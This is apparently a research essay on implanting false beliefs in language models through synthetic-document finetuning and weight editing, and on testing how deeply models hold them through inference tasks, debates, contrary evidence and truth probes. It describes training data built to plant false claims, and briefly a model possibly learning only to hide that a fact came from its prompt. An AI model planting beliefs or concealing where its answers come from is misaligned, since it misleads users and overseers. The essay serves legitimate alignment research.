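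To reduce these difficulties, they revised the rewriting instructions repeatedly and found that short subjects and answers, placed close together with as little context as possible, worked best. To test whether weight editing did poorly because SDF received so much more material, they also generated many different rewrites of each claim and applied them all. Performance did not improve consistently, which counts against that explanation.

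Other features of the experiment may have put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage. Slocum and colleagues applied it to a model with 70 billion parameters, while the largest model in Fang and colleagues' main comparison had 8 billion. Suresh and Hariharan got uneven results on newer models, so success on one architecture does not guarantee success on another. Slocum and colleagues also describe changing the first of the two matrices in a layer's small neural network, the up-projection, whereas AlphaEdit as published changes the second. The mistake may be only in the description, not in the experiment, but a replication should check it.

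A fairer comparison of weight editing and synthetic documents would use each to implant the same single association. Researchers could implant only the baking temperature, once with an edit and once with documents that mention nothing else, and then ask the model about recipes, oven programs and maintenance budgets. If editing still did poorly, the format of the claim would be a less likely explanation. The published comparison does not separate method from format, so its low scores for editing reflect both the shallowness of the edits and the difficulty of expressing a narrative as a list of replacements.

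The test format hampers AlphaEdit partly because the method handles only a subject and its new answer, so the difficulty is not entirely an artefact. A fact learned in pretraining is connected to many others, and belief depth measures whether an implanted proposition acquires similar connections. To make a model treat 450°F as an ordinary fact about baking, a method must supply those connections or get the model to work them out.

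## Drawing consequences from the proposition and acting on it

A baker who believes that cakes bake at 450°F can use the belief in two ways. If someone asks how long ovens last in a commercial bakery, the baker can infer that such hot ovens probably wear out early, which requires reasoning from the proposition to something else. If someone asks for a sponge recipe, the baker writes "450°F". This requires almost no reasoning, but the baker has to recall the proposition without being asked about temperature.

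Slocum and colleagues treat drawing consequences from a proposition and acting on it as parts of generality, but a model could do either without the other. It might reason correctly about hot ovens when a question prompts it to, yet still write 350°F in its recipes. Or it might write 450°F in every recipe without drawing any conclusions about ovens.

### Ripple effects and multi-hop questions

Early tests of weight editing checked whether a model preferred the new answer in the edited sentence and in paraphrases of it. In 2023 two research groups began to test whether edited models also drew consequences from the new answer.

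In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use "ripple effects" to mean the further changes that an edit requires. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains thousands of edits, each with test questions. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. To test logical generalisation, the benchmark checks whether the model also names Prince as Carminowe's sibling. The model should also combine the edit with other facts, for example to name the professions of Prince's siblings or the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should give the same answers when a question calls him "Prince Roger Nelson". Other facts should stay the same, including that Tyka Nelson is Prince's sibling.

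Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures. Average accuracy for the weight-editing methods was still only 38% to 66%. When a question used another name for the subject, accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting, but logical generalisation was much less reliable. After edits with ROME, the rank-one method, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that scores are lower for popular subjects because more facts depend on them. For example, an edit that moves Rome from Italy to France should also change the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city.

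Drawing consequences also turned out to involve more than one ability. In GPT-2, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each of the two kinds of combination. MEND, a method that trains a second network to produce the edits, scored 39.1% on logical generalisation but only 17.0% and 13.6% on the combinations.

The same models did better when the prompt stated the new fact in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". Accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher than with ROME in GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher in LLaMA. These models could therefore make many of the inferences, but the edits failed to give them a usable premise.

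Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains of facts, using questions that required up to four linked facts, or "hops". In one example, they changed the creator of the film character WALL-E from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and moved the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. They then asked which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in. After the edits, the right answer is Beijing. They asked each question in three wordings and counted it as correct if the model got any of them right.

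The results for GPT-J, in per cent, show how little recall guarantees.

| Model | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Multi-hop questions answered | Answered with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Written reasoning helped the ROME-edited model considerably, because the model could reason from an edited fact once it had written the fact down. However, it still answered only half as many questions as the unedited model.

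Part of the difficulty comes from which layer is edited. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested GPT-J on two-hop questions that it had to answer without written reasoning. To say which country the world's tallest building is in, a model identifies the building in its earlier layers and looks up the country in later ones. Suppose an edit in layer 5 moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain. By the time the model has identified the Burj Khalifa, the computation may have passed layer 5, in which case the model never retrieves "Spain". He, Chen and colleagues call this "hopping too late". With edits in layer 5, the model answered 28.3% of questions correctly when the edited fact was the first link and 3.9% when it was the second. With edits in layer 20, the figures were 3.3% and 10.0%.

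Editing layer 5 alone gave an average of 16.1% over both kinds of question, and copying each edit into six layers raised this to 31.6%. But on a separate test, the share of neighbouring facts that survived fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became far more repetitive. Other methods try to propagate edits more selectively. *ChainEdit* (2025) applies logical rules to work out which other facts to change, but the paper still calls logical generalisation the most challenging kind of ripple effect.

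### Causal implications and Fermi estimates

The ripple-effect tests use encyclopaedia facts with short answers. Slocum and colleagues instead asked open questions that didn't mention the implanted proposition but whose answers should depend on it. Some concerned its causal implications, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, and others asked for Fermi estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget.

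On both tests, prompted models and SDF models often gave answers that fitted the implanted claim, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. Some of the effects extended to questions only distantly related to the claim. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets.

For example, in the universe context for one of the subtle claims, traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The context calls this effect "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring" and credits it to an invented researcher, Elena Marconi. For the causal test, a user asked whether a master's course in finance should require more psychology and neuroscience or focus on quantitative methods. The SDF model and the prompted model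 both recommended psychology and neuroscience and cited Marconi's research. The edited model gave arguments for each side and recommended a balance.

For the Fermi test, a user asked for the annual tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the north-eastern United States that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance. If the false theory were true, demand for such programmes should be higher. The SDF model's calculation assumed 14 programmes with 68 students each and tuition of $64,350, which gave about $61.3 million. The model reduced this to $53.3 million to allow for dropouts, then added $12.7 million from research partnerships, which is not tuition. The other two models only multiplied their three assumptions.

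| Model | Programmes | Students per programme | Tuition | Total | Cites the false theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDF | 14 | 68 | $64,350 | $66.0 million | Yes |
| Prompted | 23 | 20 | $50,000 | $23.0 million | Yes |
| Edited | 17 | 25 | $55,000 | $23.4 million | No |

The totals do not distinguish the models that used the claim from the one that did not. The prompted and edited models reached almost the same figure, and the SDF model, which cited the theory at length, assumed the fewest programmes. The difference is in the explanations. The judge is instructed to count an answer as fitting the false claim only if it treats specific details of the claim as real, so an estimate that merely leans in the direction the claim implies does not count.

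That rule prevents false positives, but it makes the Fermi score a measure of whether a model brings the claim into its reasoning, not whether the claim changes the result. A more direct test would compare many estimates from the trained model with many from the unaltered one. For bakery maintenance, a model that had absorbed the cake claim should tend to assume shorter oven lifetimes, even in answers that never mention 450°F.

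### Other languages and varied documents

Slocum and colleagues also translated their direct questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. SDF models gave answers consistent with the implanted claim as often as in English, although all the training documents were in English, so the claim is not tied to particular English wording. The questions tested whether the models could access the claim, not whether they could draw inferences from it. The claim carried over to other languages just as well in prompted models, so the test does not distinguish a claim in the weights from one in the prompt.

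The experiment on document diversity is more informative about inference. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. In the least diverse set, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Greater diversity made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved performance on the tests of generalisation. A model trained on paraphrases could therefore state the claim about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it made much less use of the claim.

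Slocum and colleagues conclude that diverse documents force the model to integrate the claim broadly into its existing knowledge. But the model may instead be repeating consequences stated in the documents. For example, a language model asked to write an oven manual for a world where cakes bake at 450°F may include a passage on how often to replace the heating elements. A model trained on that manual could then repeat this consequence without inferring it. Varied documents cover more consequences than paraphrases do, so both explanations predict the same improvement. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could choose some consequences in advance, remove every document that mentions them, and test whether the trained model still infers them.

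### Neighbouring beliefs inside smaller models

An experiment with truth probes tested for changes in the activations of two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, rather than relying on what the models wrote in answer to open questions. The training documents supported one of three false claims: a set of wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, or the idea that the results of mathematics depend on location. Each claim was paired with 20 test statements that it would make more likely but not strictly imply. For example, one statement for the planet claim was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025.

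The table gives the average probe reading before and after training, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

| Claim | Model size | The claim itself | Its likely consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3 billion | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 |
| Cake baking | 8 billion | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| Dwarf planet | 3 billion | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| Dwarf planet | 8 billion | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
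| Variable mathematics | 3 billion | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| Variable mathematics | 8 billion | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

The reading for the claim rose every time. In the smaller model, the readings for its consequences also rose, but so did those for some unrelated statements, so part of the spread was probably indiscriminate. In the larger model, the readings for unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, and the readings for consequences rose for only one of the three claims.

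These readings are weak evidence about how much either model believed. The probe gave the dwarf planet claim a score of 0.94 in the smaller model before any training on the subject, so the score can't be a straightforward measure of what the model had learned. It is also unclear how far the readings for the claim's consequences should have moved, since astronomers could find a dwarf planet without any school changing its curriculum. Training the same models on a true claim that was new to them, and measuring how far the readings for its consequences moved, would provide a standard for comparison.

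### Fine-tuned knowledge in multi-step reasoning

A larger study, *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025), found less favourable results for fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 models on datasets ranging from writing styles to facts about the world. The models had trouble applying what they had learned in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples. The problem persisted when the researchers controlled for the amount of information and for data augmentation (adding reworded copies of the training material).

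They also found that models generalised much better from training on questions and answers than from training on documents or articles, and sometimes retained numbers less well than categories. Both findings are relevant to the cake claim, because it concerns a number and SDF teaches it through documents. But Slocum and colleagues found that training on documents worked as well as their best version of training on conversations.

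The studies measured different things, however. Zhao and colleagues measured how well models apply new knowledge. In the tests by Slocum and colleagues, an answer can count in favour of the implanted claim if it cites the claim's details, even if the reasoning built on them is unsound. The SDF model's tuition estimate is an example, since it includes income that is not tuition. A model could therefore have a high belief rate and still be poor at multi-step reasoning with what it had learned.

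### Acting on the proposition in practical tasks

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models act on an implanted claim by giving them "downstream tasks," such as programming a smart oven or writing a recipe page, in which the claim is relevant but is not the subject of the question. Prompted and SDF models used the claim consistently, except when it was one of the egregious ones. Edited models seldom used it. The prompted models' success calls for caution in reading these results as evidence of belief, because a model that is only playing along with its instructions can also pass the test.

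In one task, a user asked the model to improve a high-frequency trading algorithm that could identify important price levels but not predict whether prices would bounce off them or break through. The user listed several tools and said, without mentioning Fibonacci, that human traders seemed to cluster their orders around "certain percentage-based retracement levels".

The SDF model proposed building Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring into the algorithm. It cited Marconi's research and wrote code with the price levels given in the universe context (23.6%, 38.2% and 61.8%). The prompted model also named the theory and used the same levels, with a fallback to other levels if accuracy proved too low. The edited model designed a system for sending price alerts to traders, which was not what the user had asked for. Its plan included Fibonacci levels as one of several technical indicators but showed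 no sign of the false theory. Real traders use such levels, so the numbers alone are not evidence of the implanted belief.

This task gives the model a lot of help. The user describes clustered orders and asks about models of trader psychology, which comes close to describing the false theory. In the universe context, high-frequency trading firms already build the theory into their algorithms, and one hedge fund improved its predictions by 23% by doing so. A model could copy that practice without working out what the theory implies for its own task.

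*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes how to avoid this problem. The researchers implanted beliefs to test whether models seek reward, and they wanted the training documents to convey facts without showing any AI model acting on them. Otherwise a trained model might imitate the behaviour in the documents, and a change in its own behaviour would not be evidence about its motives. The same precaution would strengthen the tests of belief. For example, documents about cake temperatures could leave out smart ovens, so that a model programming one would have to apply the claim itself.

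The trading task also shows that acting on a proposition in these tests is still close to asserting it. The model writes a plan and some code, but the transcript contains no tool results, and no trade takes place. If a model with working tools set a real or simulated oven to 450°F, researchers could score the setting directly, without a judge to interpret the answer.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares two kinds of training and reports a different result. In the first, researchers trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions. The effect weakened on questions further from the original topics, but it carried over to a practical task that measured gender bias. In the second, they used SDF to implant claims about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis.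 This changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions, but it did not change behaviour on practical tasks or answers to loosely related questions.

### Why the results on action differ

A belief leads to action only when combined with a goal. Someone who wants a good cake recipe supplies the goal, and the implanted temperature then determines what the model should write. A claim about conditions on factory farms does not determine what to put in a dinner menu unless the model also gives weight to animal welfare. Training on political opinions may change such priorities directly, which would help explain why it affected behaviour more readily. If so, the workshop result is weaker evidence about whether the models believed the claims than about whether they had a reason to act on them.

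A model must also use the proposition when it is relevant to a task. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking*, models trained with SDF reliably stated the implanted belief when asked directly, but often didn't show it in practical tasks. The researchers suspected that the cause was the tag Slocum and colleagues put at the start of each training document, since a model may learn to associate the facts with the tag and use them less when it is absent. They removed both the tag and the ordinary web text from the training data. Slocum and colleagues had added these to stop models from bringing up the implanted subject where it didn't belong, so a measure that keeps a claim out of irrelevant conversations may also keep it out of relevant tasks.

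Differences in scoring could hide this kind of failure. The belief rate leaves out ambiguous answers, and in the practical tasks the judge marks generic answers as ambiguous. If a model relied on the false theory in 10 of 100 trading plans and the other 90 were generic, its belief rate would be 100%. Slocum and colleagues could therefore report high rates for models that other researchers would describe as rarely acting on the claim. Publishing the share of ambiguous answers with each belief rate would show whether this happened.

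The model's earlier associations probably also matter. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that SDF can steer later generalisation predictably when it adds new associations, but works less well when it has to override existing ones. Models had presumably learned nothing about Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring before, but they had been trained on a lot of text about factory farming and baking cakes. This fits the weaker results for egregious claims in the practical tasks.

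These explanations could all be true. The studies used different claims and different tasks, so they can't show how much each factor contributes. They do show that a correct answer to a direct question is poor evidence that a model will act on the claim.

### How many consequences a believer must draw

Nobody draws every consequence of what they believe. A person can know that a shop closes early on Wednesdays and that today is Wednesday, yet still set off for it after it has closed. If a criterion for belief required drawing every consequence, people would count as having hardly any beliefs, and language models as having none.

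Since belief depth is a comparison with ordinary facts, it offers a more reasonable standard: an implanted proposition should yield about as many consequences as a comparable pretrained fact does in the same model. The results from Zhong and colleagues show how much difference this makes. Unedited GPT-J could recall every single fact in their chains, yet it answered only 40.5% of the multi-hop questions. Measured against that figure, the ROME model's 7.4% is a relative score of

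7.4 / 40.5 ≈ 0.18,

and with written reasoning the score is 19.9 / 39.5, or about 0.50. Forgotten edits explain little of the shortfall. Even if every correct direct answer came from the 84.6% of chains in which the ROME model could recall all the facts, its success rate on those chains would be below 9%. ROME therefore falls well short even of this lenient standard.

The equivalent figure for SDF would require, as a baseline, how often a model uses an ordinary fact about baking, such as that yeast makes bread rise, in its safety advice and budget estimates. Slocum and colleagues instead compare the trained model with the unaltered one, which shows how far training moved the answers. If a model seldom uses ordinary facts in this way, an SDF model that often mentions 450°F might be using the implanted claim more than it uses real knowledge.

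The choice of consequences matters as much as the number. Some consequences in the benchmarks do not necessarily follow from the proposition. For example, RippleEdits has a rule that siblings have the same mother, but half-siblings may not. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, a model that declines to name the sibling's mother might be reasoning well, but the benchmark would count its answer as a failure. Fair tests would use consequences that are close to the proposition and settled by common knowledge or the universe context.

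Wrong answers also differ in how strongly they count against belief. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them, declined to answer in 45%, and gave some other wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%. The old answer is the clearest evidence against belief in the new claim, because it suggests that the original fact still guides the model. A refusal or an irrelevant answer shows only that the model did not use the new claim successfully.

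The same distinction applies to action. A model that has supposedly learned that cakes bake at 450°F might leave the temperature out of a recipe, but a person who believed the claim could carelessly do the same. If the model writes 350°F, it is acting on the fact the implanted claim was meant to replace.

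## Holding the proposition under challenge and scrutiny

Robustness is the degree to which a belief survives challenge, but different challenges call for different responses. Suppose someone believes that cakes bake at 450°F. A friend who asks, "Are you sure?" gives them no new information about cakes. A colleague who argues that the crust would burn before the middle was done may reveal a conflict with something they already know. A teacher who shows them a cookery textbook that gives 350°F provides new evidence, which should often change a reasonable person's mind.

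Slocum and colleagues asked open questions about the implanted claims, applied all three pressures, and had the judge score the answers as in the other tests. SDF models kept most of their claims, except some of the egregious ones, while prompted and edited models often lost theirs. The published transcripts follow one false claim through several tests. The claim is that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022, by 52% to 48%. About 59% of voters rejected the amendment.

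### Being told to doubt

The first test used a system prompt stating that someone had just trained the model on something false and that it should therefore "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Belief rates fell only slightly in SDF models but substantially in prompted models.

The SDF model answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, "according to verified information". The prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it, and used its real name, "Value Them Both", instead of "Value the Unborn", the name in the implanted story. The edited model also gave the correct result and wrote that it was not bound by any fine-tuning.

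The edited model's answer is the hardest to interpret because the edit may never have affected this question, in which case the model had no claim to abandon. To find out whether the warning changed the answer, researchers would need to ask the edited model the same question without the warning.

The prompted model has both the claim and the warning in its prompt, but its weights still favour the true result. The warning pushes the model back towards that result. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting does not truly change a model's underlying beliefs, a reasonable inference given how easily the model can produce the true answer.

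The SDF model's persistence is less impressive than it may seem. The warning that the model had been trained on something false was true, but it didn't identify the false belief, so the model had little reason to give up that belief in particular.

Slocum and colleagues also varied how much they told the models. In one prompt they only asked for scrutiny, in another they added that some of the model's recent answers had supported a false belief, and in a third they also said that the belief came from fine-tuning. Even with the fullest warning, SDF models lost only a little belief, while prompted models lost much more. It made little difference whether the warning was in the system prompt or the user's message.

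In a related test, the researchers surrounded the question with up to ten unrelated, provocative clauses. This can defeat behaviour that fine-tuning has instilled only superficially, but it did not lower belief in SDF models. Their answers therefore seem to be more than a reflexive response to a direct question.

### Thinking for longer

A model might keep an implanted claim only because it answers without first reasoning through the claim's problems. To test this, Slocum and colleagues used SDF on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. They implanted six claims, including those about cakes and Kansas, with two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff categories.

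The researchers lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, or told the model to think for between five seconds and a full working day. The fourth method enforced an exact number of tokens by cutting off reasoning that ran too long and preventing the model from stopping early. The instructions always told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted other facts.

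None of these methods consistently reduced belief. In one answer about cakes, the model noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. The tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because beyond that the model only repeated itself. The tests therefore reveal little about models that can reason productively for much longer.

The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims but towards the implanted claim on more plausible ones, so extra reasoning did not consistently move it towards the truth.

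Slocum and colleagues caution that models may not have been trained to question their beliefs when they reason. Later training might teach this skill, though they also think it may be too specialised for developers to emphasise. The model may also tend to stay consistent with whatever it wrote first, true or false. In that case, the low rate of switching would be due more to how it reasons than to how deeply it holds the belief. Measuring how often the same model changes its mind about ordinary facts would help distinguish these explanations.

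### Finding the error in a text

In another test, Slocum and colleagues showed the model an answer that fitted the implanted claim, told it that the answer contained false beliefs, and asked it to identify them. The model then answered the original question again.

In the Kansas example, the SDF model and the prompted model both falsely said in their first answers that the amendment had passed. When asked for the error, the SDF model raised a confused objection about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model identified the result as the error and reported that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment.

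Asking the model for criticism worked better against egregious claims. In some cases it helped slightly more when the researchers attributed the text to another model than when they told the model it had written the text itself. Who wrote the text does not change the facts, so this difference must come from how the model treats the two supposed authors.

The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law produced a particularly clear split. When the SDF model solved physics problems, it used the false law

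F = Gm₁m₂/r³,

in which doubling the distance between two bodies divides the force by eight. But when it had to criticise a text that stated this law, it correctly identified the law as false. The true law has r² in place of r³, so doubling the distance divides the force by four.

One explanation is that training made the false law easy to retrieve without erasing the true one. When a physics problem requires a formula, the model supplies the one that appeared in thousands of recent training documents. When asked to find an error, it compares the text with everything else it has learned about gravity, most of which supports the inverse square law. The model may therefore have no single view of gravity that it uses for both tasks.

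The wording of the request may also contribute, because it assumes that the text contains a falsehood. The model therefore has to name something, and an unusual law is an obvious candidate. A useful control would give an unaltered model a correct text about gravity with the same instruction. If it often marked the inverse square law as false, the request itself would be causing some of the apparent disbelief. Without that control, the gravity case is good evidence that the belief is inconsistent across tasks, but weaker evidence that the model privately disbelieves the implanted law.

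### Being argued with

In the debate test, Claude 4 Sonnet tried to persuade the tested model that its claim was false, following instructions to point out contradictions the claim created. The conversation lasted four turns, which in the Kansas transcripts were an opening question and three rounds of objections. SDF models usually kept their claims and often tried to persuade Claude to accept them, while prompted models often gave in.

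The Kansas debate shows how much this kind of test depends on the quality of the objections. Claude argued that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow to have immediate legal consequences. This argument is poor because a simple majority of voters is enough to amend the Kansas constitution. The SDF model explained the result by high turnout in rural counties. It later praised its opponent's "meticulous analysis" and agreed that the situation was complex, but it never stopped treating the amendment as law.

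A stronger objection would have been that the implanted story places some of the opposition vote in Camden County, and Kansas has no county of that name. Claude repeated the name without pointing out the error. The transcript therefore shows that the SDF model withstood persistent criticism, but not how it would have responded to a stronger objection.

The prompted model at first defended the claim that the amendment had passed. It then apologised and mentioned "re-reading the original text", but still maintained the claim. By the end it called its account "problematic", but never stated that voters had rejected the amendment. If the judge labels such an answer ambiguous, the belief rate does not show that the model stopped defending the claim.

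In a separate test, Slocum and colleagues confronted the models with facts about the outside world that contradicted each claim. For the gravity claim, such a challenge could be that planets would not keep stable elliptical orbits under an inverse cube law. SDF models generally kept their claims, often replying that the matter required "a nuanced understanding", which is vague enough to fit both the claim and the fact that contradicted it. This answer counts as robust, although a person who reasoned this way would seem evasive.

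More recent tests used shorter challenges and smaller models. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used SDF to train 25 separate versions of Qwen3-8B, each on one false fact. They asked each model whether its claim was accurate, then told it that reliable sources disagreed. Finally, they claimed to have checked authoritative references and told it to correct itself. The SDF models resisted these challenges better than an unaltered model with the claim in its prompt or a model trained to accept whatever facts its prompt supplied.

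The SDF models also did best on questions that took the true fact for granted. One about cakes might be, "Since cakes bake at 350°F, how long should I leave this one in?" To stay consistent with the implanted claim, the model has to correct the user without being asked about the temperature. These questions usefully supplement open debate, because in ordinary conversation people contradict a belief in passing more often than they attack it directly.

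For the two rebuttals, Sutradhar and Roger's score is the share of all 200 conversations in which the model asserts the claim both at the start and at the end. If a model asserts the claim at the start of 100 conversations and still asserts it at the end of 90 of those, it scores 45%, although it kept the claim in 90% of the conversations where it first asserted it. A low score can therefore mean that the claim was never firmly implanted, not that the model gave way easily. Reporting both percentages would distinguish the two cases.

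The challenges also contain very little to reason about, because the user refers to authoritative sources without naming or quoting any. A model that gives up a true belief after such a message is too compliant, so holding firm is at least partly the right response.

### Being shown evidence

SDF models' belief in the implanted claims was much less stable when they were given a detailed source that contradicted it. Slocum and colleagues placed a model in a fictional setting where it could search the web. They wrote the beginning of its answer, in which it had already run a search and retrieved the full description of the world where the reference fact is true. This belief then fell sharply.

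The SDF model probably returned to the true claims because of a general tendency to trust sources in the context, rather than because its implanted beliefs were shallow. The researchers ran the reverse test by giving the unaltered model, which had only its ordinary knowledge, a search result that described the false world. For most kinds of fact, it adopted the false claim about as often as the SDF model returned to the true one.

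The effect also depended on how the information reached the model. A description in the system prompt influenced the model least, and a web page that it had apparently found for itself influenced it most. Descriptions from users fell in between and were more persuasive when the user expressed more confidence and authority. Every version affected the models much more than arguing with them or telling them to scrutinise their beliefs did.

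This ordering makes the evidence test harder to compare with the others. The debater had to argue from contradictions, whereas the search result gave a complete alternative account over several paragraphs. It may be easier for a model to adopt a complete account than to work out what is wrong with its own. To measure the effect of evidence more precisely, researchers could give the debater the same source and vary only whether it quotes the source or argues from it without quoting.

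Someone who implants a belief in an AI agent that can browse the web can't rely on the belief surviving, because one detailed page may be enough to reverse it.

### Robustness and stubbornness

Holding on to a belief is not always a sign of depth. People who understand baking will ignore a stranger's unsupported "Are you sure?", but they will reconsider if several good cookbooks contradict them. A belief that no evidence can change could score highest on a simple robustness test, even though evidence can change ordinary factual beliefs.

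Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, give this difference a precise form, using a coin whose probability of landing heads is unknown. They separate a belief's content, which is what it predicts now, from its weight, which is how many new observations the prediction is worth. An ideal observer with no initial preference who has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses predicts heads next with probability

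p = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

One head in two tosses gives a predicted probability of heads of 0.5, and so do 20 heads in 40. After one more head, the first prediction rises to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51. The two beliefs had the same content, but the one based on more evidence moved less.

To measure weight in language models, Li and colleagues varied the proportion of heads in the old evidence, appended *m* new tosses, and recorded how the prediction changed. If *a* is how strongly the final prediction depends on the old proportion, and *S* is how strongly it depends on the new one, the weight is

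w = m · a/S.

For the ideal observer, *w* equals *n*, the number of old observations. If a model's prediction after 16 new tosses depends three times as strongly on the old evidence as on the new, its old belief has the weight of 16 × 3 = 48 tosses.

One of their results is a good argument against treating resistance as depth. They instructed models to treat the probability of heads as exact, regardless of any observations. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, no model revised its figure in response to new evidence. The formula gives this belief unlimited weight, even though the models were following a single instruction. Ranking beliefs by resistance alone would therefore place it above any belief based on real evidence.

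The result also depended on the form of the question. When Li and colleagues asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, four models did revise the instructed figure. Tests of implanted claims could have the same problem, since a model may keep asserting a claim under one form of question and drop it under another, as happened with the gravity claim.

There is also no absolute standard for how much resistance is right. Across nine models, a written-out record of 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, and a summary of the same record carried as much as 9 to 151. If models misjudge the weight of evidence directly in front of them, researchers can't expect them to give an implanted belief the weight an ideal reasoner would.

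### Comparison with true facts

A model's defense of an implanted claim should therefore be compared with its defense of similarly peripheral facts that it learned in pretraining. For example, a model fine-tuned to say that cakes bake at 450°F could also be challenged on the baking temperature of bread, which the fine-tuning did not cover. Both tests should use the same model because fine-tuning may change how it argues in general.

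A good test would include both unsupported and well-supported challenges. Suppose a model keeps an ordinary belief about bread in 90% of conversations where the user only expresses doubt, and in 40% of those where it reads a detailed contrary source. If it kept an implanted claim about cakes at similar rates, that claim would be as robust as ordinary knowledge. If it kept the claim in 90% of both kinds of conversation, the claim would be harder to dislodge with evidence than ordinary knowledge is. If it kept the claim in only 30% of the conversations with unsupported challenges, the belief would be shallow.

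Researchers could refine this test by varying the amount of evidence, as Li and colleagues do with coin tosses. They could show the model one, two, four and then eight contrary sources, and record how many it takes for the model to abandon each belief in half of the conversations. The sources would have to be independent and equally detailed for both facts, or the results would reflect differences between the sources rather than the beliefs.

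No published study appears to make this comparison in full. Sokol and colleagues did not implant any facts, and most of the facts they used were far more central than a baking temperature. Sutradhar and Roger applied their two rebuttals to false facts, although their collection pairs each false fact with a true counterpart that could serve as a control. Slocum and colleagues come closest, because they use paired search results to measure how easily evidence moves both an implanted claim and the ordinary knowledge it replaced. But they compare an SDF model with an unaltered one and cover only one of the three pressures.

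Li and colleagues did not test fine-tuned or edited beliefs either, but they suggest an experiment that would help compare the methods. Researchers would train two models to make the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability. They would then show both models the same contrary observations and measure whether the models' predictions change at the same rate. SDF resembles the first kind of training and weight editing resembles the second, so a difference would suggest that how a claim enters the weights affects how much evidence it takes to overturn it.

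## Internal resemblance to facts the model already knew

The tests of generality and robustness measure only what a model writes, and training can change that without producing the corresponding belief. If developers rewarded a model for every recipe that said 450°F and every debate in which it defended that figure, it could learn to pass both tests while still representing the claim as it represents other falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger faced this problem when they rewarded a model for acting on a false fact without mentioning that the fact came from its prompt. They cautioned that the model might have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt. Activations provide a separate check because the reward depended only on the text.

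If a model holds an implanted claim such as "cakes bake at 450°F" the way it holds ordinary facts, its activations for that claim should resemble those for known truths, and its activations for the true statement "cakes bake at 350°F" should resemble those for known falsehoods.

### The standard truth probe

To test this, Slocum and colleagues used logistic regression to fit a truth probe to activations from layer 35 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They built 200 general-knowledge items from DBpedia14, a dataset of short descriptions of real things, each with a category such as company, artist or plant. One item describes a Colombian airline, Líneas Aéreas La Urraca, and offers two categories. The item is a true statement if the answer given is the right category and a false one otherwise. The probe received only the activation vector at the last token. The items were unrelated to the implanted claims,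 and the researchers checked that the probe also worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

They then took two-option questions about each implanted claim and paired each question with both of its answers. An implanted claim passes if the probe gets both answers wrong, classifying the one that fits the claim as true and the one that fits the reference fact as false. The score is the share of such errors, so it involves no judge, unlike the belief rates in the behavioural tests.

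Requiring both errors rules out one trivial explanation. Training or prompting might shift every reading upwards, so that all statements look truer. Let *h*_F be the activation for the answer "450°F" and *h*_R the activation for "350°F". The probe reverses the pair only if

w·h_F + b > 0 > w·h_R + b, which implies w·(h_F − h_R) > 0.

The constant *b* has dropped out of the second inequality, so a shift that affects both answers equally can't reverse their order.

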